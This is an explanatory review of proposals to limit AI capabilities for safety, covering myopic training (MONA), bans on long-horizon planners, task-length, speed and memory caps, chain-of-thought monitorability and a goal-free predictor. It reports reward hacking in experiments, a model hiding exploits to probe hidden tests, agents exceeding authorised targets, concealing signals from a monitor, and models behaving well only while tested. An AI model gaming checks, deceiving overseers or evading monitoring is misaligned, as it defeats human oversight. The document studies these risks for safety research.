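In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set where every answer was the same, and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but did much better on the good tests.

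In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. In the data, the applicant's cash flow matched the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. A second model watched for mentions of nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance stayed about the same, and it scored roughly as well as a model can without using nationality.

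The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole for double the reward. An agent with a horizon of one step never learned this.

These experiments show that the method can work, but they are far simpler than the work agents do now, and each environment was designed to contain a tempting hack. More recent evidence suggests that such hacks also occur in realistic work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. MONA is meant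 to discourage this kind of hack, in which an early submission is valuable only for what it reveals.

### What MONA gives up

The MONA models earned less measured reward in the coding and loan tests, but lost nothing that their designers wanted. This is partly because the researchers chose tests where the extra reward always came from cheating. MONA could make an agent less useful when a long-term strategy is good but people can't see why. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer would have given it a low score, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it.

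MONA would only make an AI worse at Go, since the rules define winning perfectly. But when an AI runs a company or a laboratory, a baffling action that earns a high reward might be a brilliant strategy or a reward hack. The overseer may not be able to tell which, so MONA gives up the brilliant strategies to avoid the hacks.

The method also depends on how well the overseer can predict. When the researchers added large random errors to the overseer's predictions in the grid, the one-step agent often failed at the task, and the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed. It could still do the task without blocking the camera at a range of horizons, but a developer would have to find that range without knowing what the hack looks like. Looking several steps ahead also weakens the guarantee, because each future action within the horizon depends on rewards further away, so distant rewards can indirectly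 influence the present action.

The overseer has to judge plans by how they look beforehand, which excludes much of what people normally learn from experience. This is because letting it see what happens next, which could improve its predictions, can also bring back the problem. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan test, by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job and using the result as the approval score, the hidden signals about nationality returned.

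Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because they considered those systems too weak to need it and thought people used them for relatively low-stakes work. They made an exception for developers who penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, because training over the full horizon can then teach the model to evade the monitor. The general advice may be out of date, given the cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR did detect that cheating, and Farquhar and colleagues prefer better monitoring to MONA as long as monitoring can detect the problem.

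### A ban on long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose banning developers from building the most dangerous long-term planners. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. They argue that any agent that plans over a long term has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the chance. They think tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent, because it has reason to behave well until the test is over.

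Cohen and colleagues conclude that the law should not permit anyone to build "sufficiently capable" agents that plan far ahead, and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting, so that regulators learn of a dangerous project in time to stop it.

The case for this limit depends mostly on the claim that tests can't reliably identify dangerous agents. If they could, a regulator could ban only the agents that failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The most natural explanation is that the newer model behaves better, but Cohen and colleagues' argument implies that a capable planner that recognised the test would get the same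 score. This result isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it still seems to be some evidence of better behaviour.

Other proposals would allow such agents under supervision. Osogami shares the concern about human extinction but would regulate agents by the length of the action sequences they carry out alone, which an authority can observe more easily than a system's aims. Tech Policy Press' *AI agents why we should strategize on governance* recommends monitoring agents that take on long-term goals and giving each one an ID, an idea from Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues. Kolt also co-wrote the proposal for a ban, and the two ideas are compatible because IDs could cover the agents that remain legal. However, if Cohen and colleagues are right, monitoring is a poor substitute for a ban, because a capable planner would behave well under monitoring too.

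A ban also needs a definition of long-term planning that a regulator can apply before anyone builds the agent. This is hard because a MONA agent, for example, might work on a project for weeks even though its training never rewarded it for anything beyond the current step. A law that defined long-term planning by the training objective would permit this agent, while one based on project length would forbid it. The first definition fits the argument about incentives better, but a regulator would have to inspect the developer's training methods to apply it. The second is easier to check but would prohibit far more useful work.

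### What long tasks are worth

Companies now sell agents in large part for long tasks. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as a model people can delegate professional work to. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

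The usual measure of this ability is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of software tasks, and METR records how long they need. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

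where t is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The measure describes how difficult a task the agent can manage. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person, and the measure reveals nothing about how far ahead the agent weighs consequences.

The best models have more than once become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made the next measurement even less certain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's horizon was about 11 hours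 if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

METR added longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The rate of growth is more certain than the length itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people normally differ, the estimated task lengths would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

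If the trend continues, agents will be able to handle tasks about ten times as long a year from now. Limiting them to one-week tasks would sacrifice almost no usefulness today, but in a year it would rule out tasks ten times that long that the best agents could otherwise manage. Any fixed cap sacrifices more usefulness as agents improve, and the pressure to raise it grows too.

However, agents do much worse on everyday work than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that were two to four hours long. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares two estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from METR's data gives 26.7 hours for the best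 models of September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for work inside the company, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) also found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, although newer models came closer than those from a year earlier.

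A cap on task length mainly reduces the AI's usefulness for software and other work whose results a computer can check. Someone who needs dependable help with messy office work already has to divide it into short pieces and check each one, so a one-hour cap would change little for them. But a programmer who can let an agent run for days and then test the result would lose a great deal.

### When a shorter horizon improves results

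A short horizon can make a system more useful, as Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015). They considered a system that learns an imperfect model of its world from a limited number of observations and then plans with it. The user cares about rewards discounted by a factor γ*, such as 0.99. The system could plan with the same factor or with a smaller one, γ.

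Their mathematical bound on how much reward the system loses has two parts. One comes from ignoring later rewards, and it is proportional to

(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ))

The loss from short-sightedness is zero when γ equals γ* and grows as γ falls below it. The loss from errors in the model of the world is proportional to 1/(1−γ)², because small mistakes add up over a long plan, and it shrinks as the system gathers more observations. Reducing γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the factor 1/(1−γ)² from 10,000 to 100. When observations are scarce, lowering γ can reduce the loss from model errors by more than it increases the loss from short-sightedness, so the best γ is smaller than the one the user cares about.

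As an analogy, a person who plans a month of outdoor work around a forecast for each day may do worse than someone who checks tomorrow's forecast each morning and decides again.

Recent planners behave the same way. *HaM-World* varied only the number of simulated steps in four control tasks and left the trained model unchanged. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps in every task. At 20 steps, planning took more than three times as long as at the standard setting of 6, and performance was 8.8% to 85.8% lower in three of the four tasks. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), which tests language-model agents, every model chose correct actions less often when it had to predict three steps instead of one.

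For a weak system, a shorter horizon can be both safer and more useful. The gain in usefulness disappears as the system's knowledge of the world improves, because its errors shrink while the rewards it ignores stay as large as before. The systems that people most want to keep short-sighted understand the world well enough to carry out a takeover, so they would lose the most usefulness from the limit. The result of Jiang and colleagues concerns how far ahead a system plans, so it doesn't directly support a cap on the length of tasks.

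### Whether short-term training produces short-term aims

The main objection to a short training horizon is that it may not produce a system that cares only about the short term. Training rewards behaviour, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour. For example, an agent might acquire a goal it can reach only in a year's time. During training on one-hour tasks, its best strategy would be to do each task well, so that the developer keeps it and later deploys it. It would then earn the same rewards as an agent that cares about nothing beyond the hour, so training would put no pressure on it to change.

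A short horizon removes one source of such a goal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent's training objective gives it no incentive to influence later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them. They add that hidden long-term strategies would probably take the agent a little effort at each step, so training might slowly weaken them.

But language models have another source of long-term goals, because they are first pretrained on text by people who have such goals, like saving for retirement or founding a company. The pretraining objective is very short-sighted, since the model only has to predict the next token, yet the resulting models write coherent essays and carry out plans. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue a hack because of a "character" its developers gave it, even though reinforcement learning never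 encouraged the hack. They also cite Richard Ngo's 2020 criticism of short-sighted training, which warned that a model could learn to pursue goals within a single long session.

An accident in the loan experiment suggests that a model's earlier habits can survive training. In one run the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The ordinary model still left nationality out and hid it in the tone instead. The researchers think it probably tended to avoid the subject before their training began, so it seldom tried the behaviour that would have earned the reward. If a long-term aim were equally well established, short-horizon training might not remove it either.

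The objection is much weaker for a system that learns everything from short-horizon rewards, like the agent in the grid, which had no earlier training from which to pick up other goals. For language models, a short horizon is best seen as a way to avoid adding long-term aims during reinforcement learning, when developers now train agents on longer and longer tasks. It can't remove aims a model already has. A developer could test for long-term aims by letting the trained model give up some reward now for a much larger one later, but a model with a long-term goal might recognise the offer as a test and turn it down.

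## Limiting speed, memory and hidden reasoning

Since training on short tasks may leave a model with long-term aims, people still have to supervise it, and they can do so only if they can follow its actions. An agent that takes a thousand actions while its supervisor reads about the first ten is effectively unsupervised. An agent that remembers all its past sessions can pursue a plan that no one could detect from a single session. If it works out the plan inside the network, the supervisor sees only the resulting actions. A developer could therefore make the system act at a pace people can follow, forget between sessions, and do its long reasoning in text that people can read.

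These limits mainly protect against loss of control. They protect less against misuse, because a criminal can wait overnight for a slow answer and keep notes between sessions.

### Artificial stupidity

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) was an early attempt to quantify such limits. An AI is artificially stupid at a task if its designers deliberately limit it to roughly human ability. Chatbot programmers had long added typing errors to make their programs seem human, and video-game designers make enemies miss their first shot. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to use the same idea for safety, by building a general AI no more capable than an average person. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy, 2020) later treated artificial stupidity as one of two rival long-term approaches to AI safety.

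The 2018 proposal starts from estimates of what the human brain can do:

| Resource | Human figure | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most about 10¹⁵ bits, at one bit per synapse | About 10⁷ bits; anything above 10 gigabytes is "unsafe" |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers to stored items |
| Processing time | About 100 milliseconds for a complex image, and longer for choices with more uncertainty | Similar delays, built in |
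| Computing | At most about 10¹⁷ operations per second | No more than a person uses, with further limits on the algorithms |
| Clock speed | Neurons fire at up to about 200 Hz, against 2 GHz for a processor | No figure, because the brain does far more in parallel |
| Arithmetic | No figure | Less computing power for mathematics |

The storage limit is far below the human figure because hard drives with the brain's capacity would have cost at most about $50,000 in 2017. Trazzi and Yampolskiy took the figure of 10⁷ bits from the computing pioneer Alan Turing, and read him as saying it was enough for a machine to pass as human in conversation. But in the passage they quote, Turing estimated that the machine would need up to 10⁹ bits, and thought engineers could already build storage of 10⁷ bits in 1950. The 10-gigabyte threshold is based on the size of the English Wikipedia, which is about 12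 gigabytes when compressed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy reasoned that a system with its own copy would have direct access to all human knowledge.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy ran no experiment, so their paper doesn't show that a system within these limits would be safe or would work at all. They acknowledge that general intelligence may be impossible under such heavy constraints. They also note that a slow machine could still reason better than people, and that a hardware limit fails if the system can buy computing power online.

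Several of the proposal's assumptions don't hold for current models. It applies to a general AI that imitates the parts of the brain, whereas today's general systems learned mostly from text. At two bytes per parameter, 10⁷ bits hold about 600,000 parameters, a hundredth of the size of the smallest model in Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments. The higher threshold is also a poor measure of danger, because the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained take up almost 14 gigabytes, which makes them "unsafe" despite their modest abilities. Access to Wikipedia hasn't proved decisive either, since a search engine doesn't make a weak model strong. A model that can run a short program gets exact answers to arithmetic problems, however badly it calculates by itself.

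### Three kinds of speed limit

An operator can slow a system's output, so that the same answers and actions arrive later. It can restrict how many copies run in parallel. Or it can allow less computation per answer, which makes the answers to hard questions worse. (A ceiling on the computation used in training is a different measure, which limits overall intelligence.)

Slowing the output is useless without a limit on copies. Suppose a supervisor can follow 100 actions an hour and an agent takes 1,000. Slowing the agent tenfold brings it down to 100, which the supervisor can manage. But if the user may start ten copies, the total is

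10 copies × 100 actions an hour = 1,000 actions an hour

and the supervisor is as far behind as before, with ten threads to follow instead of one. A useful rule has to cap the number of copies multiplied by the speed of each.

The slower copies take longer over work that they can't divide. If one full-speed copy takes an hour to do a job, and a fraction p of the job can be shared equally among ten copies running at a tenth of that speed, the ten copies take 10(1 − p) + p hours. That is one hour when the whole job can be divided and 5.5 hours when only half of it can. Searching a large program for flaws is easy to divide, but a proof in which every step depends on the previous one can't be divided.

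A cap on total speed would limit the damage an agent can do before anyone reacts. When agents under evaluation at AISI acted against real organisations on the internet, staff needed roughly an hour after discovery to contain the incident. An agent that acts once a second can take 3,600 actions in that time, or 360 if the operator has slowed it tenfold. A cap helps against harm that builds up gradually, such as copying files to one server after another, but it doesn't help much if a single action does the damage, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

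How much usefulness an AI loses when slowed down depends on whether someone is waiting for it. A coding agent five times faster than a person completes a 40-hour programming job in 8 hours. Slowed tenfold, it takes 80 hours, twice as long as the person. The agent may still be cheaper, and a firm that starts the job on Friday might not mind the wait. But programmers also use agents interactively, trying a change, running the tests and trying again, and this becomes tedious when each reply takes ten minutes instead of one.

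A speed cap could reduce safety in defence against cyberattacks, because attackers can avoid the cap by using an open-weight model. Suppose an attacker's agent needs three hours to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, and a defender's agent needs two hours to prepare and test a repair. At full speed, the defender finishes an hour before the attacker. If the cap slows the defender's agent to a tenth of its speed, the repair takes 20 hours and is ready 17 hours after the attack.

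Live services would lose the most. A spoken translation that arrives after one second is useful, but one that arrives after ten seconds makes conversation awkward. A bank that checks card payments for fraud can't keep every customer waiting at the till for a minute. Any speed limit low enough for a person to read everything would disrupt these services.

Slowing particular actions makes more sense than slowing the whole system. An agent could read, calculate and draft at full speed but wait before transferring money or deleting data. The mandatory delays before sensitive actions in Luuk's simulation follow this idea. A programmer would then wait at the final release instead of at every test. A defender would still lose time if installing a repair counted as a sensitive action.

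Cutting the computation per answer is a less attractive way to help supervisors, because today's models use much of that computation to write out their reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, found that longer written reasoning generally makes a model's behaviour easier to predict. A limit that shortens the reasoning may therefore give supervisors less information.

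### What persistent memory adds

A language model doesn't normally learn from its conversations. Its weights stay the same, and it loses the text it was working with when a session ends. Persistent memory keeps records outside the model. The system saves them as it works, searches them when a new task begins, and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads.

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) focuses on an agent's records of events it took part in. Episodic memory covers events, such as a trip to Paris, rather than general facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. People use it to plan and solve problems as well as to recall the past, and patients who lose it often struggle to imagine future events in detail. DeChant expects agents to benefit in similar ways, for example by finding a past success and adapting it to a new task.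 Giving the model its entire history each time would be very inefficient, and the history of an agent that runs for decades would almost certainly be too long.

DeChant's main worry about loss of control is that memory makes sustained deception possible. An agent that deceives people over several weeks has to keep track of what it did and what it told them. Memory could also help it learn when safety audits happen and what they cover, so it can behave differently at other times. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiment DeChant cites only weakly supports limiting persistent memory. In a simulation that pressured GPT-4 to do something illegal, the model deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. The scratchpad was working space for the current task, so the result doesn't show what happens when an agent remembers earlier sessions.

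Memory also creates risks that don't require bad intentions. A household robot may remember things about a family that a company or government would like to know. Its memories could also lead it to do something nobody expected. In DeChant's example, the robot sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. Later, when someone asks it to bake cookies, it enters the neighbour's flat to get sugar, because it never understood that the owner had asked permission.

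DeChant also lists safety benefits of memory. An agent's memories could let people check what it has done, explain why it did it, and verify that nobody has used a civilian system for military purposes. But most of these benefits require only a record that supervisors can read. An operator could keep a full log without showing it to the agent, so these benefits are a weak argument against limiting what the agent remembers.

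DeChant's remaining benefit supports the limit. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its own history isn't public. If the operator controls the records, that history is probably the easiest information to withhold from the agent.

DeChant would allow memory, but people should be able to understand the memories, add or delete them, and detach the whole store from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. A store of plain-text notes could meet these conditions fairly easily, but memories spread through the model's weights would not, because unlearning methods are still unreliable. A criminal could use the right to delete to erase evidence, so the supervisors' log would have to be separate from the memory that the user controls.

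Without memory between sessions, the assistants and agents of 2026 would be much less convenient for ongoing work. A personal assistant would ask about the same allergies and appointments every time. A coding agent would reread the project each morning and might retry a repair that failed the day before. A research agent could finish one experiment but would need a person to tell it what the previous five had found. The loss would be small for someone who asks unrelated questions and larger for a company that wants an agent to look after a project for months.

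Much of this usefulness would remain if the agent kept readable notes for each project and the operator deleted them at the end. The agent could still pursue a hidden plan within a project, but it couldn't use what it had learned about audits in other projects. The operator would also have to restrict where the agent can save files, because any file it can find again works as a memory.

### Reasoning that people can read

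Before answering a hard question, most leading models write a chain of thought, text in which they work through the problem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this text limits how much a model can do unseen. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but it can't move from a higher layer back to a lower one. To build on a result from the top of the stack, the model has to write a token, which then enters at the bottom. If a model has 100 layers and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a chain of dependent steps can run through about 100,000 layers, but it can't pass through more than 100 without going through written text.

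*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turned this argument into a measure. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps. Some designs increase it greatly. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times, so four loops would raise the 100 layers in the example to 400. A latent reasoning model feeds lists of numbers back into itself instead of words and may not need to write out any of its reasoning.

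Korbak and colleagues distinguish the need to think out loud from the tendency to do so. A model may write out its reasoning on an easy task because training made this usual, but that tendency could change. On a sufficiently hard task, an ordinary transformer must write out its reasoning. They think many of the most severe risks involve tasks this hard, such as planning an escape to other servers without anyone noticing. They also warn that some dangerous actions take little reasoning, and that the number of such actions will grow as models do more reasoning within their layers.

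If a rule capped opaque serial depth, models would still have to write out their longer reasoning as text. Unlike a speed cap, this limit would still hold in a downloaded model, because it is part of the model's design. It would not guarantee that people can understand the text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) discusses also requiring the text to look like reasonably clear natural language, but leaves open whether this is wise. Developers might then train the reasoning directly to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate account of what the model is doing. They would also find it harder to predict whether a model would comply.

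*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that a model's written reasoning often helps it but is often an imperfect report of the process behind its answer. This is a good reason not to treat harmless-looking reasoning as proof of safety. It is a weaker objection to a depth cap, which limits how much computation the model can do between tokens even if the written reasoning is incomplete.

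Monitoring a model's written reasoning can have considerable practical benefits. Guan and colleagues found that a monitor shown only the chain of thought did much better than one shown only the model's actions and answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents in a hacking incident involving the AI company Hugging Face if it had been running at the time.

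### What written reasoning costs

*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that waiting time grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning, and memory use grows with the square of that length. Written reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, while existing latent methods typically use about ten steps. If latent methods worked equally well in leading models, requiring those models to write out all their reasoning would make hard questions far slower and more expensive to answer.

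Developers can often make models that write out their reasoning easier to monitor by using more computation. Guan and colleagues found that a developer could often replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model was much easier to monitor and only slightly less capable, but it used more computation per answer. They call this extra computation a "monitorability tax". They scored a monitor by multiplying the share of target cases it caught by the share of other cases it correctly left alone, so random guessing scores 0.25.

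Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured a similar trade. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to shorten its reasoning. Another model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4, according to how much of the necessary argument it contained and how easily a person could follow it. Next, they retrained the shortened model with the reward

r = (1/|o|) × [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)]

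where x is the question, z the reasoning, o the answer that followed and |o| the answer's length. The term p(o | x, z) is the probability the model gives to that answer after that reasoning, and p̄(o | x) is the average probability over all the reasoning texts it wrote for the same question. The reward is high when the reasoning makes this particular answer much easier to predict. A second term penalised changes in how the model gets from a given text to an answer, which discourages it from giving words private meanings.

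| Test | Rating before shortening | Rating after shortening | Lost rating regained by retraining | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% | 80% |
| Broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% | 82% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% | 73% |

In science, the developer could regain more than half of the lost readability by giving up a fifth of the savings. The exchange was much worse in mathematics. Accuracy stayed the same or improved on the academic and mathematics tests, so regaining readability took more computing but didn't cause more wrong answers. However, shortening had lowered the ratings by less than a third of a point. Both versions of the model also reasoned in words, so the experiment doesn't show what a developer would lose by giving up latent reasoning.

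Readability also depends on what training rewards. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training only for correct answers lowered legibility by 2.1 points, while training only for faithful reasoning raised it by 1.5. An unusual design doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. In *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues found that a model that repeatedly refines a passage of text, instead of writing it token by token, was about as easy to monitor as the comparable Gemma 4. A rule against every new architecture would therefore give up some usefulness for no clear gain in safety.

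Limiting hidden reasoning probably sacrifices more usefulness in the leading models than it did in earlier ones. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and can do far more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still legible. Media reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If a model's strength comes partly from reasoning between tokens, a developer can't restore the old limit without losing some of that strength.

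Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers weigh monitorability when deciding whether to train or release a model, and return to an earlier version if monitorability declines. They do not ask for an unconditional rule, because some ways of training a model's reasoning directly might make it safer. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the design, so that they can check whether the model still needs to write out its reasoning. They note that a company may be reluctant to accept the disadvantage unless its competitors do the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting the decline in monitorability itself, so disclosure alone may not be enough to keep this limit in place.

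## Limiting what it can do without a person

Supervisors can restrict a model's actions even when they can't follow its reasoning. Knowledge and intelligence do no harm until someone acts on them. For example, a model that has worked out how to rob a bank does no damage if it can't connect to the bank's computers. Restricting actions also leaves the model's abilities intact, so a vaccine researcher can still ask it about viruses.

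However, people can also cause harm by acting on a model's answers, as in the pathogen scenario. Limiting autonomy therefore protects mainly against loss of control and against criminals who would have an agent do the work.

### From answering questions to acting freely

Autonomy is a matter of degree. In this table, each level keeps the dangers of the levels above it and adds new ones.

| What the system may do | Routes to catastrophe that open | Services that become possible |
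|---|---|---|
| Only answer questions | People misuse its advice, or its answers mislead them into a disastrous decision | Explanations, diagnoses, forecasts, drafts |
| Act, with a person approving every step | The person approves a harmful step without understanding it | Bookings, payments, changes to files |
| Act freely within set permissions, and ask before risky steps | Steps that look harmless add up to serious harm, or the agent finds a gap in its permissions | Overnight programming, long research tasks, routine office work |
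| Act freely | The agent copies itself or gathers resources before anyone reacts, or a criminal delegates a whole campaign to it | Running a business, answering a cyberattack at any hour |

A person who approves every step can stop an agent from copying itself to another server, if the request makes clear what the agent is about to do. Approval by the user doesn't help when the user is a criminal, who would approve the harmful steps. To prevent misuse, someone other than the user, such as the company that runs the model, must be able to block steps.

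Even a system that only answers questions could cause a loss of control if it had goals of its own. For example, it might hide a back door in code it writes for users. Taking away its tools would make this harder but would not remove the motive.

### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI that would have no such motive. They think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Removing any one of these properties would, in their view, prevent most kinds of loss of control. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but have no goals, and its only action would be to state a probability. If one of these restrictions failed,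 the other might still hold.

The system would have a world model, which would propose theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Neither would carry anything over from one question to the next. For scientific work, the system could estimate which experiment would best distinguish between the competing theories, and people could run that experiment.

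A chatbot learns to imitate what people write, including their lies and ambitions, whereas Scientist AI would learn to explain why they wrote it. If a website claims that a supplement cures colds, the training data would record only that the website made the claim. The system would have to estimate separately whether the supplement works. The website might make the claim because the supplement works or because the website sells it, and the results of a clinical trial would make one explanation more likely than the other.

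The training would also never reward the system for what happens after it gives an answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this consequence invariance. The developers would train on a fixed set of data, and they could not choose between two versions by comparing how accurate their predictions were after release. Otherwise they might favour a version whose forecasts come true because people believe them. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail. MONA also ignores later rewards, but it still trains an agent to win an overseer's approval.

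### Using the predictor as a guard

A system that only estimates probabilities can't book a flight or repair a program, but it could check the actions of agents that do. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action leads to harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Safety rules are often vague, so the system would consider every plausible reading of a rule and estimate the chance that the action violates the rule under at least one of them.

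The 2026 paper gives an exact version of the test for the predictor's own answers. The guard withholds an answer if

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) ≥ α

where p₁ is the probability of harm if the system gives the answer, p₀ is the probability if it stays silent, and α is a threshold that the designers choose. If an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the left side is about 0.69, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 withholds it.

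This kind of guard has two drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues say that it must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so guarding a leading agent requires a second leading model. The test also assumes that doing nothing is safe, but in an emergency ward or during a cyberattack it can be the most harmful option. The 2026 paper leaves such cases to a separate analysis.

### How strong the safety argument is

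The same paper argues that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Its main result is the bound

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The paper groups predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody can yet calculate either number for a real system.

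Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration and don't assume independence in the theorem. Real errors would probably be far from independent. A predictor that wrongly rated emotional dependence on a chatbot as harmless could misjudge all 10,000 messages for that reason alone, so dangerous predictors may be much more common than the example suggests.

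The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could build such an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next and having another program carry out each answer. They proposed using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests of this kind.

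LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of a predictor, but accuracy is only part of usefulness. Even with a perfectly accurate predictor, people would still have to do most of the work that an agent could do for them.

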